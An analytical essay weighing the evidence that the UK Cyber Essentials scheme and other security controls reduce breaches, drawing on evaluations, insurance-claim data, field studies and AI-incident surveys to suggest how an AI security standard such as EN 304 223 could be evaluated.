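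The scheme still uses the same five groups of controls. Firewalls let in only the network traffic an organisation needs. Secure configuration means setting up devices to run only the services they need. User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, with no more access than their work requires. The fourth group is malware protection, and the fifth is security update management, which means installing fixes for known flaws.

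An organisation can get the basic certificate by answering an online questionnaire, which its board signs off and an outside assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The requirements are the same at both levels, and both certificates last a year. In the 12 months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held the basic certificate and 9,905 of them also held Plus.

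Cyber Essentials matters here because the government commissioned a process evaluation of it and then an impact evaluation. The research company Pye Tait Consulting carried out both.

### What the process evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023) examined why organisations joined, what it cost them and how easily they met the requirements. The evaluators surveyed 528 current users, 47 lapsed users, 95 companies that issue certificates and 74 organisations that had never held one. They did not inspect any systems, so they learned what people thought of the controls but not whether the controls were in place.

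About a third of users (34%) said they joined mainly because a public sector contract required it. Organisations spent an average of £4,941 to get certified, including new equipment and consultants, and 38% of users did not find the controls easy to meet. Of the companies that issue certificates, 36% were not confident that they all ran the scheme consistently. Some of these companies said that applicants made false statements to pass. Other people close to the scheme worried that the fee gave assessors a motive to pass applicants, but nobody knew how common either problem was.

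The evaluators also suggested that a later study could measure impact by comparing breaches or insurance claims between organisations with and without the scheme. They warned that breaches are rare, that victims may not want to disclose them, and that insurers might not share their data. They also looked at the scheme's theory of change, which sets out how it is supposed to produce its benefits. It included the assumption that the scheme's measures make organisations more secure, which an impact evaluation would ideally test.

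### An impact evaluation that didn't count attacks

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 users of the scheme in late 2023, of whom 532 had a current certificate and 74 had let theirs lapse. It also surveyed 516 organisations that had never been certified. It used a comparison group instead of surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, because this was quicker and the scheme had already been running for many years.

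They decided against measuring the number of successful attacks, for the reasons they had given a year earlier. An older survey by another research firm, Britain Thinks, shows how such a measure could mislead. Half of certified organisations said they had been targeted in the past 12 months, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Certified organisations probably notice more attacks, though they may also be more attractive targets, so the difference doesn't show that certification causes attacks. One large organisation told Pye Tait Consulting that since certification it had recorded more incidents but fewer successful ones.

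The evaluators therefore asked users about their perceptions. Most users (82%) were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats (28% very confident, 54% quite confident). But a company that nobody has attacked yet can be as confident as one with good controls, and neither has necessarily seen a control stop an attack.

Some questions went to both groups:

| Question | Current and lapsed users | Never certified |
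|---|---|---|
| Concern about a successful attack in the next 12 months (1 to 10) | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Understanding of current security risks (1 to 10) | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Understanding of how to reduce them (1 to 10) | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Senior managers understand the risks | 95% | 94% |
| Uses no other security scheme or standard | 53% | 72% |

Pye Tait Consulting interprets users' greater concern as a sign that they are better informed, and the other group's high scores as probable overconfidence. Both interpretations are plausible, but if users had been less worried than the other group, that could also have been interpreted in the scheme's favour, as reassurance. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether the two groups already differed before users joined the scheme.

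The samples add to the uncertainty. The survey reached users through IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, and the companies that issue certificates. Some of these companies may not have passed it on, and nobody knows how many users received it. People who valued the scheme may have been more willing to reply. The evaluators give a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for current users, but that calculation is meant for a random sample, which this wasn't. For the comparison group, they contacted 8,845 organisations by phone and got 491 responses. They weighted these responses to match the users by size and location, but couldn't check how similar the two groups were in other ways.

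### Would users have adopted the controls anyway?

The evaluators asked users how fully they would have put each group of controls in place if they had never been certified, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The average answer was 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three.

If these answers are accurate, the scheme adds little even if the controls work very well. Suppose the controls halve successful attacks from 20 to 10 per 100 companies, and all certified companies have them. If 85% of those companies would have had the controls anyway, they would have suffered

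$$0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 20 = 11.5$$

attacks per 100 companies without the scheme. The controls prevent 10 attacks, but the scheme deserves credit for only 1.5 of them.

The answers are probably too high, though, because people can't reliably say they would have closed a gap they didn't know about. About half of the 33 users who gave follow-up interviews said that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. A large company discovered 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life, and said nobody would have been monitoring them otherwise. A mechanical engineer who ran a very small business thought he had set up his security quite well until a local specialist found weaknesses in it.

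Users had more trouble saying whether incidents had fallen. Among 315 who used the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they started doing so, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day the government published this result, Clark, the cyber security minister, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". She gave no source, but may have been referring to St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires the firms in its network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. It reported about 80% fewer incidents, but that figure is only a before-and-after comparison at one company.

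### 200 vulnerabilities and four imaginary firms

Such and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does it work?*, tried to assess the controls without relying on anyone's opinion of their own security. They designed four hypothetical firms and their computer networks, then randomly sampled 200 vulnerabilities from a list of ten thousand real ones. They found that 137 could affect at least one of the firms. For each of these, they considered what would happen if an attacker tried to exploit it against a firm with the Cyber Essentials controls.

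The controls fully or partly mitigated all but two of the 137 vulnerabilities (98.5%). Pye Tait Consulting reports that 69% were fully mitigated and 29% partly. The summary of the impact evaluation instead cites a 2015 version of the research, which put the share mitigated at 99%, and omits the later study's split between full and partial mitigation.

The study shows that five groups of controls can cover a wide range of technical flaws. It doesn't show that they stop 98.5% of attacks, because attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, makes this objection and notes that attackers only ever use about 5% of known vulnerabilities.

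At that rate, attackers would use about seven of the 137. If the two that the controls didn't mitigate were among those seven, the controls would help with only five, or 71%. If neither was, the controls would help with all seven. The published percentage is consistent with either case. Such and colleagues also assumed that firms install updates promptly, so their result describes companies that comply all year.

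### Where the 92% comes from

The best-known evidence for the scheme is that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) included this figure in September 2024. In a speech that October, Clark said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security, and "we can now prove that it does". The impact evaluation published the same day still gave an older figure of 80%.

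Anne W says the 92% figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. It compares organisations with and without a certificate, but she doesn't say who the uncertified organisations were, how many there were in either group, or how many claims they made. The 80% figure came from claims in 2022, and the uncertified organisations in that comparison had the same insurance policy, according to the NCSC's annual review for 2023. An infographic from NCSC (2022) gave an even earlier figure of 60% for small and medium-sized organisations.

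The change from 60% to 92% fewer claims in about two years could mean that the scheme has become more effective. The NCSC and IASME made the biggest update to the controls so far in January 2022. But the firms in the comparison may also have changed, or there may have been too few claims for a stable estimate. In a hypothetical example, 5,000 certified firms have the insurance and would make 50 claims a year if they claimed at the uncertified firms' rate of 1%. Four actual claims would be 92% fewer, 10 would be 80% fewer and 20 would be 60% fewer, so one bad month could undo most of the improvement. The real numbers would show whether this is a serious worry.

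The wording has also changed as the figure has spread. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview says that organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place" make 92% fewer claims, and that the scheme helps protect against almost all cyber threats. However, many firms have the controls without a certificate. In the government's 2023 survey of breaches, 20% of businesses said they followed the controls in all five areas, far more than were certified. If the insurance comparison included some of these uncertified firms, the 92% would understate how much the controls help.

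### How much of the gap could be selection

Some of the gap in claims may be a selection effect. To see how much this matters, take a number of uncertified firms that make 100 claims. The same number of certified firms make 8. If the certified firms would have made 100 claims without the scheme, the scheme prevented 92%. If they would have claimed half as often as the others anyway, they would have made 50 claims, and the scheme's own effect is

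$$\frac{50 - 8}{50} = 84\%$$

More generally, if $s$ is the proportion by which adopters would have claimed less often without the scheme, then

$$\text{effect of the scheme} = 1 - \frac{0.08}{1 - s}$$

The effect is 68% if $s$ is 75%, and 20% if $s$ is 90%. It is zero only if adopters would have claimed 92% less often without the scheme. If $s$ is higher than that, certified firms would be making more claims than they would have without the scheme.

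The older figures are much easier to explain away:

| Published difference in claims | Effect if adopters would have claimed half as often anyway | Selection needed to reduce the effect to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 92% | 84% | 92% |

If selection explained the whole 92% difference, these firms would already have been 12.5 times less likely to claim than the others. Better security staff alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. Many users also joined for reasons unrelated to security. In the impact evaluation, 35% of users said their main reason was that government contracts required certification.

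However, selection continues after a firm is first certified. The process evaluation found that 28% of the 47 lapsed users had left because they found it too difficult to keep up with changes to the controls. These firms probably have weaker security than those that stay, and any claims they make after leaving are not counted as claims by certified firms.

The selection effect could also be large because the controls themselves work. If users were right that they would have adopted nearly all of the controls anyway, most of them would have claimed far less often than other firms even without the scheme. The insurance figure would then be good evidence that the controls reduce claims, but poor evidence that certification does.

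### Differences in policies and reporting

It isn't safe to assume, as the calculation above does, that all claims are equivalent and that both groups are equally likely to claim after an attack. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* describes the policy that comes with the certificate. The policy is free to British organisations that have an annual turnover below £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in. The insurer, AIG, pays up to £25,000 for costs such as legal advice, data recovery and lost business, and the organisation usually pays the first £1,000. The policy doesn't cover money stolen electronically or cyber fraud.

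An organisation can't renew this policy without renewing its certificate, so it is unclear who the uncertified holders of "the same" policy were in the NCSC's earlier comparison. They may have bought similar cover separately. A firm that pays for insurance may do so because it expects to need it, and it will know that it is insured. A certified firm that ticked a box to get free cover may have forgotten about it by the time it is attacked, or may claim on a better policy that it already had.

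Differences of this kind can change the result considerably. Start again with 100 claims from uncertified firms and 8 from certified firms, and suppose that:

- half of the uncertified firms' claims were for stolen money, which the free policy wouldn't cover, so only 50 are comparable;
- certified firms claimed on the free policy for only half of their comparable incidents, so they really had 16;
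- certified firms would have had half as many incidents as the others anyway, or 25 instead of 50.

The scheme's effect would then be

$$\frac{25 - 16}{25} = 36\%$$

These three assumptions are guesses, though none is extreme, and other differences would make the scheme's real benefit larger than it appears from the claims. The free policy comes with a 24-hour helpline, which might encourage certified firms to report problems that others would handle themselves. Certified firms may also detect more attacks. If uncertified firms had to pay the first £5,000 of a loss, their smaller incidents would not appear in the data.

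The insurance data make it likely that certified firms suffer fewer costly incidents than uncertified ones, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular percentage. Several large biases would have to combine to produce the whole gap. AIG or the government could easily improve the data by publishing the number of firms and claims in each group, broken down by firm size, type of cover and cause of claim. Separate figures for Cyber Essentials Plus would help show whether false answers on the questionnaire are a serious problem. If they are, firms whose systems an assessor has tested should make fewer claims than otherwise similar firms with only the basic certificate.

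Even a large effect on certified firms wouldn't show that the scheme reduces attacks across the country. Only about 0.6% of the UK's 5.6 million organisations were certified. If attackers who failed against those organisations turned to others, the extra attacks would be spread too thinly to notice. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that the low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

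### What carries over to AI

Like other companies, AI companies have laptops, passwords and servers that attackers can use to steal a model or its training data. The evidence on Cyber Essentials applies to that part of an AI company's security, at least against attackers who use common methods. It applies less to attacks by foreign intelligence services, because the scheme was not meant to stop targeted attacks.

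Insurance claims and surveys of certified firms provide little evidence about attacks on AI models themselves. Security update management, one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, works because suppliers find flaws and issue fixes, and an assessor can check that a company has installed them. No supplier can issue a fix that reliably stops prompt injection. The five controls also don't stop a customer with a valid account from copying a model. A company could therefore meet every requirement of Cyber Essentials and still have an AI assistant that a competent attacker can hijack.

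The two kinds of standard also differ in how much one can learn from a certificate. Cafcass, a public body that advises the family courts in England and is certified under Cyber Essentials, installs security patches within 14 days of their release. Two organisations that do this have much the same protection against known flaws, but the same isn't true of two developers that have met EN 304 223's testing provision. The average effect of complying with that standard would therefore be a less reliable guide to its effect on any one developer.

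Some lessons from the Cyber Essentials evidence also apply to AI standards. Developers who comply with an AI standard will probably express confidence in it, as 82% of Cyber Essentials users did, but evaluators shouldn't treat that confidence as a measure of protection. Estimating how many published prompt injections a standard's controls would block would be a static test, with the same weakness as the study by Such and colleagues.

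Insurance claims may also leave out much of the harm. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into paying a false invoice, a policy like the one bundled with Cyber Essentials might exclude the loss as cyber fraud. If a rival copies a model, the developer might have nothing to claim for even if it noticed, because its business wasn't interrupted and it has no data to recover. An insurer could therefore receive very few claims from compliant AI companies even if both kinds of attack were common.

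There will also be far fewer companies to study. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025, and an AI standard may have only a few hundred adopters in its early years. Suppose 200 developers comply and 1% of similar companies make a claim each year. Even if the standard did nothing, the chance that none of the 200 would claim in a given year is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

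If compliant developers made no claims and other developers made only a few, the headline figure could be 100% fewer claims. An evaluator would need several years of data, or an outcome more common than insurance claims, to tell whether the standard works.

When the government commissioned an impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials, the scheme had been running for nine years, and it was too late to measure how secure its users had been before they joined. AI standards have the advantage of being new. Evaluators could still record which controls AI companies have, and how well their systems resist attack, before most of those companies adopt EN 304 223.

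## Field studies of security controls and what causes fewer breaches

A certificate covers many controls, so a standards committee can't tell from the 92% difference in Cyber Essentials claims which controls are worth requiring. Field studies compare organisations that have a particular control with those that don't, in conditions where real attackers choose their targets and methods.

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 of these studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* Eleven came from industry, including insurers, insurance brokers and firms that rate other companies' security, and seven came from universities. Each study related controls to an outcome that matters to a whole organisation, such as an insurance claim or a ransomware attack. The reviewers extracted 128 results, each relating one variable to the outcome. The studies defined and measured controls too differently for an average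 to mean much, so the reviewers looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

### Exposure and patching

The strongest predictor of security incidents was an organisation's attack surface, meaning everything in its systems that an attacker can reach, which depends largely on the organisation's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of its network. Dozens of measures of its security explained only another 3%. A standard can do little about the number of addresses and domains, because a company can't reduce it without giving up business.

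A company can reduce the rest by hardening its systems, for example by closing unused network connections and removing services it doesn't need. The insurance broker Marsh asked its clients whether they had each of 11 controls and compared the answers with their claims. Some of the results are below, with the percentages calculated from Marsh's ratios:

| Control | Claim rate without the control, divided by the rate with it | Difference in claims |
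|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% fewer |
| Limits on administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% fewer |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% fewer |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% fewer |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% fewer |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% fewer |

Marsh tested each control separately, but a company that hardens its systems probably has most of the other controls too. If the six effects were independent, a company with all six controls would be over 140 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none. That isn't believable, so the ratios must partly measure the same difference between well-run and badly run companies.

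How quickly companies install security updates was the second most reliable predictor. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software its supplier no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Fast patching could also just be a sign of a competent IT department, but Woods and Seymour point out that engineers know how patching works. It removes flaws that attackers could otherwise use. This is a good reason to believe patching prevents some breaches, but it doesn't show how many.

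Claim rates also differed widely between customers of different suppliers. The insurer At-Bay recorded about 19 claims per 10,000 companies that ran Microsoft's email server themselves, compared with 7 per 10,000 that used Google's cloud email. Companies that still run their own email server may have other old equipment, so switching to Google might not remove the whole difference.

### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

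Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. Microsoft studied its customers' accounts and found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. In Google's data, checks using a person's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet MFA ranked last among Marsh's 11 controls.

Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may roll out MFA unevenly. If a company protects 950 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can still use a stolen password for one of the other 50. They also suggest that Marsh's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers, or that Marsh's simple comparison may be misleading.

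The two results may not conflict at all, because one counts compromised accounts and the other counts insurance claims. Suppose 31% of claims begin with a stolen password, and MFA prevents 99% of those. Total claims then fall by

$$0.31 \times 0.99 \approx 31\%$$

which is Marsh's result. The share of claims is invented to fit, but it shows that a nearly perfect control can rank last if it blocks only one of the ways in. The same could happen with AI. A filter that stopped 99% of prompt injections would barely reduce a company's losses if most of its attackers used stolen passwords.

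Selection may also explain part of the 31%. A study by the security firms Arete and Cyentia found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

### Does the quality of a control matter more than having it?

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They infer that policies requiring specific controls are "unlikely to result in risk reduction". If they are right, a standard like EN 304 223 has a serious problem, because an assessor can often check only that a control exists.

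The first claim has some support, since every company patches eventually and speed distinguishes good patching from bad. But the largest ratio in Marsh's study came from a yes-or-no question about hardening, and companies that answered yes for any of the 11 controls made fewer insurance claims. Marsh also asked clients three questions about how they had implemented MFA, and MFA still came last when the analysts combined the answers. This is evidence against uneven implementation as the reason for its low rank. A better test would measure, at the same companies, both whether a control is present and how well it is implemented, then compare how well each predicts insurance claims.

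The claim about requirements is weaker, because evidence that a control has a modest or varying effect doesn't show what happens when a government or customer makes companies adopt it. That would take a comparison between companies that face the requirement and similar ones that don't. A requirement can also specify how well a control must be carried out. For example, Marsh found that companies that patched severe flaws within seven days were less likely to file an insurance claim, and an assessor can check whether a company meets that deadline.

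Woods and Seymour object that a general deadline wastes effort, because attackers never use most known flaws and the usual severity scores are a poor guide to the ones they do use. This is a good argument about effort, but a company that patches everything also patches the few flaws that attackers use. Woods and Seymour would rather governments published better information, such as the American cyber agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. They think such information may partly explain why patching works so well, although they have no comparison group for that claim either. A standard could combine the two ideas by setting a short deadline for flaws in the catalogue.

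Their conclusion is still a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI standard. "Logging and monitoring" ranked fourth in Marsh's study, but an operator that complies with EN 304 223 by collecting logs that nobody reads may not get the same benefit.

The evidence also comes from commercial sources. Microsoft and Google were evaluating their own products, and neither would have wanted to publish a failure. Insurers have less reason to favour a product, but outsiders usually can't check their data or methods. Woods and Seymour, who declare no conflict of interest, are somewhat reassured that the best results were for chores like patching, which are hard to sell. They also warn that researchers study what they can easily measure, often by scanning a company's systems from the internet. Such scans can't detect whether anyone reviews an AI agent's permissions, so a lack of evidence for such controls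 shouldn't count against them.

### When victims buy security

Selection usually makes controls look better than they are, because careful companies are more likely to adopt them. But companies also adopt controls after an attack, and this reverse causation can make the controls look worse.

Suppose attackers hit 200 of 1,000 companies during a year. At the end of the year, half of the victims buy a new security product, and so do 10% of the other 800. A researcher then asks all 1,000 whether they have the product and whether they suffered an attack in the past 12 months:

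| | Companies | Attacked in the past year | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the product | 180 | 100 | 56% |
| Don't have it | 820 | 100 | 12% |

In the table, companies that bought the product were more than four times as likely to have been attacked as those that didn't. Every attack happened before anyone bought the product, so the table can't show whether it prevents attacks.

Sokol and Wang, in *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, describe a study in which companies with a technology committee on their board were more likely to report breaches. The committees are unlikely to have caused the breaches. Companies may set them up after an attack, or the committees may help uncover attacks that other boards never hear about. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) examines another response to breaches, hiring security staff, and distinguishes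 hiring meant to improve protection from hiring for show.

### A natural experiment in Israel, or something close to one

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a government survey of Israeli companies to avoid reverse causation. The Central Bureau of Statistics ran the survey in 2020 and 2021 for the national cyber agency. Answering was compulsory, and 2,020 of the 2,500 companies selected responded. They reported which of 20 controls they had and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months.

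In a simple comparison that adjusted for differences such as company size and industry, each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident. Companies with all six controls in a basic set had a 9.5 percentage point higher chance than the rest. The six were a password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

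The researchers then used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes some companies adopt more controls but is otherwise unconnected to whether they suffer incidents. A lottery for free security software would be ideal. If winners averaged two more controls than losers and had an incident rate 10 percentage points lower, each control would have reduced the chance of an incident by 5 points. Losers who bought security after an attack wouldn't bias the estimate, because luck alone decided who won.

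Israel's cyber agency published a security directive in June 2017, well before the 12 months covered by the survey. Of the 993 companies that knew about it, 384 said they had fully implemented it. Without random assignment, Gandal and colleagues used this answer as their instrument, reasoning that these companies had probably adopted their controls before the incidents reported in the survey.

A rough version of the calculation needs only four averages. Companies that had fully implemented the directive had 15.8 controls and a 42% chance of an incident. The others had 14.7 controls and a 49% chance. The estimated effect of one more control is

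$$\frac{42 - 49}{15.8 - 14.7} = \frac{-7}{1.1} \approx -6.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

After adjusting for company characteristics, the researchers got a smaller effect:

| | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| One additional control | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic controls | +9.5 points | −37.9 points |

For large, high-revenue companies that sold online and used cloud services, the six controls cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Woods and Seymour cite these figures without mentioning that they apply only to this high-risk group.

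### What the Israeli estimate assumes

The 38-point reduction comes from a much smaller difference. The published estimates imply that, after adjustment, companies that had fully implemented the directive had an incident rate about 5.8 points lower than the others. They were also 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic controls. The method attributes the whole difference in incidents to the difference in controls:

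$$\frac{-5.8}{0.154} \approx -38$$

This is correct only if implementing the directive had no effect except through the six controls. The directive was more than 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues treat a company's claim to have fully implemented it as a sign of vigilance. But a vigilant company probably also configures its controls more carefully, trains its staff better and reads its logs. If those habits accounted for half of the 5.8 points, the effect of the six controls would be 19 points instead of 38.

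The instrument may not fully solve the timing problem either. The researchers accept that some companies may have implemented the directive because of an incident, and calculate that this would make their estimate too small. The estimate could also be too large, because the bureau asked about implementation after the incidents. A company that had just discovered a gap in its defences might have answered "partial" instead of "full". Incidents would then have affected the instrument and made the controls look more effective than they are.

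The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.09 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although it falls below that threshold in a test only for a reduction. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the six controls runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. An earlier version, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), used a different statistical model and four basic controls, and estimated a fall from 69% to 21% for a different group of large companies. One of the four was keeping backups, which help a company recover from an attack but seldom prevent one. The estimates therefore probably reflect a company's general security rather than the effect of the particular controls listed. The researchers draw no conclusions about individual controls.

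The survey also counted failed attempts as incidents if staff had to deal with them. Only about 10% of the companies that had handled an incident said it had caused harm. The study is decent evidence that better-protected companies have fewer attacks to deal with, but it doesn't measure how many fewer serious breaches they suffer. The change of sign may be its most useful result, because the simple comparison alone would suggest that security controls do harm.

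### Hospitals that adopt security in form only

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. It distinguished substantive adopters, which make security part of their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which mainly want to look secure. Emily Block compared symbolic adopters to people who buy an alarm system for the sticker and never turn it on (University of Alberta, *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well*, 2018).

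The researchers counted how many security technologies each hospital had, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more of them to suffer fewer breaches and found the opposite. When they separated symbolic from substantive adopters, they found that having more technologies was associated with a rising risk of a breach over time among the symbolic adopters. The increase among substantive adopters was not statistically significant.

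Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to group hospitals by how their risk of a breach changed over the years, then named the groups for how properly they seemed to use their technology. Nobody visited the hospitals to check. Because the model grouped hospitals by breach risk in the first place, a difference in breaches between the groups can't show that using the technology properly prevents them.

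The researchers did have some independent support for the names. They had used organisational theory to predict which hospitals would adopt security only symbolically, and six of their seven predictions were right. For example, the high-risk hospitals were more often small, old and run for profit. But such hospitals may also have less money for security, which would explain the pattern just as well as a wish to look good. The seventh prediction was that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but most were in the other group, and the researchers found a reason for this afterwards.

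The high-risk group also seems to have been very small. By 2013, its estimated chance of a breach in the model was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model fits that year reasonably well, the high-risk group can't have included more than about 5% of hospitals.

The count of 938 breaches also includes some incidents more than once. When a company that owned many hospitals had a breach, the researchers counted it once for every hospital, because most of these companies kept a shared index of patients. The recorded number jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, which may reflect a few breaches at large hospital groups. The total includes breaches caused by accidents and careless staff as well as successful attacks.

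Reverse causation is also possible, because the main analysis used each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period, including any it bought after a breach. Angst and colleagues checked for this by comparing technologies in one year with breaches in later years, and report that the results hardly changed. Kwon and Johnson reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2014 study that separated purchases made before a breach from those made after one. Gandal and colleagues report that the study found hospitals that had invested before a breach were less likely to suffer another.

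The distinction between substance and form is still worth testing for AI standards, but researchers would have to measure it directly. Before learning which developers were later attacked, they could ask developers for their test reports and check whether anyone fixed the problems the tests found.

### ISO 27001 and payment cards

Researchers have studied ISO/IEC 27001 certification for years, but have mostly looked at its financial effects. Sokol and Wang describe a study by Hsu, Wang and Lu that found no evidence that certified companies performed better as businesses. Garg, Wang and Wilkin examined whether certification lowers the risk of a share-price crash after a breach at companies with opaque accounts. Malliouris and Simpson, cited by Gandal and colleagues, found that share prices tended to do worse than expected when companies became compliant.

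None of these results shows whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. A falling share price might mean that investors thought the certificate cost too much, or that they took it as a sign of a security problem they hadn't known about. Toftegaard's 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators comes closer to the question, but it measured the technical security of their systems, not the number of successful attacks. Gandal and colleagues describe its findings on the effect of certification as mixed.

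Evidence linking payment-card compliance to breaches is even harder to find. Counting rule violations among breached merchants is not enough, because other merchants may break the rules just as often. Rahaman and colleagues' scanner found disqualifying violations on 86% of ordinary shopping sites. If investigators also found violations at 86% of breached merchants, and the two checks were comparable, the breached merchants would be no less compliant than the rest. Investigators also search a breached company far more thoroughly than an assessor searches one that hasn't been breached, so they would probably find more violations even if the two were equally secure.

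Researchers can measure a rule's effect when it applies to some places before others. American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches at different times, and Sokol and Wang report that Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. A voluntary standard like EN 304 223 has no staggered start dates to compare, but a government could create them by requiring the standard in its contracts for some departments a year before others.

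### Surveys of companies that use AI

Proofpoint (2026), a security company, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026, and 42% of all organisations reported a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident. The press release is headlined "Half of Global Organizations Experienced AI Incidents Despite Having AI Security Controls in Place", but the half refers only to the 63% of organisations that had AI security controls.

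The press release gives no rate for organisations without controls, but the other figures imply one:

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.63 \times 0.50}{0.37} \approx 28\%$$

Organisations with controls therefore reported incidents almost twice as often as those without. This resembles the first result from Israel, and reverse causation could explain it in the same way, since a company whose chatbot has leaked customer data has good reason to buy controls. Companies that use AI more also have more to protect and more that can go wrong. A company with 50 agents that can send payments is more likely to have controls, and more likely to have an incident, than one that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings.

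Controls also help companies notice incidents. Suppose 55% of the companies with controls really had an incident and 90% of those noticed it, while 70% of the companies without controls had one and only 40% of those noticed. The survey would then show

$$0.55 \times 0.9 \approx 50\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7 \times 0.4 = 28\%$$

which are Proofpoint's figures, even though the companies with controls had about a fifth fewer incidents. These detection rates are invented, but many companies clearly can't see what their AI systems are doing. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a survey of 1,042 professionals by Check Point, another security company, in which 24% couldn't confirm whether they had had an incident because they lacked visibility.

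Another problem is that "incident" can mean more than an attack on an AI system. The most common type in Check Point's survey was employees using AI tools without permission (41%), followed by attackers using AI-generated material such as deepfakes (37%) and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services (32%). The first two can happen without anyone attacking an AI system. EN 304 223's limits on queries to a model wouldn't stop a fraudster from imitating the finance director's voice, so a count that includes deepfakes is a poor measure of whether the standard works.

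A survey by Kroll, a risk consultancy, suggests the opposite. Among companies with very low "cyber maturity", 89% reported an AI-related incident in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Better detection can't easily explain this, because mature companies should notice more incidents. But if companies rated their own maturity, some may have rated it lower because they had an incident. Kroll and Proofpoint also asked about different things. A company can have excellent general security but no controls for its AI systems, or the reverse. Both companies sell help with the problems they describe and could use either result in their marketing.

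A more useful survey would record when a company introduced each control, when each incident happened, how it was discovered and whether the attacker achieved anything. A statistics office could make responses compulsory, as Israel's did, and survey the same companies again a year later. Researchers could then compare companies that had a control at the first survey with similar ones that didn't, counting only the incidents that happened afterwards.

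## Security incidents at AI companies and what compliance would have changed

A report on a single incident may show how it happened, including which control was missing, which one failed and who had checked it. Surveys can count incidents, but they rarely include this detail. A standards committee can use such a report to find gaps in its standard, but one incident can't show how often attacks succeed.

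### Four questions to ask about an incident

1. Did the victim hold a certificate or claim to comply with a standard?
2. Did the standard cover the failure that let the attacker in?
3. Did the victim meet that requirement at the time?
4. If so, did the control fail anyway?

What a breach shows about a security standard depends on what the standard required and whether the company followed it. Suppose a thief enters a company's servers with an administrator's stolen password. If the company never claimed to follow a standard, the theft isn't evidence against one, although it may show what compliance would have prevented. If the company was certified but the standard required only a password, the standard has a gap. If the standard also required a code from a phone and the company had exempted its administrators, the requirement was sound and the fault lies with the company or the assessor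 who passed it. If the administrator did need a code and the thief tricked him into revealing it, the company complied but the control wasn't enough to stop this thief, though it might have stopped others.

Most incidents involve several failures, and an investigator has to assess each one separately. People can also disagree about whether the company met a vague requirement, such as EN 304 223's duty to test.

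### A database of 32 AI incidents

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. They examined what the attackers wanted, what caused each incident and what might have prevented it. They found that many incidents stemmed from not following good security and privacy practices.

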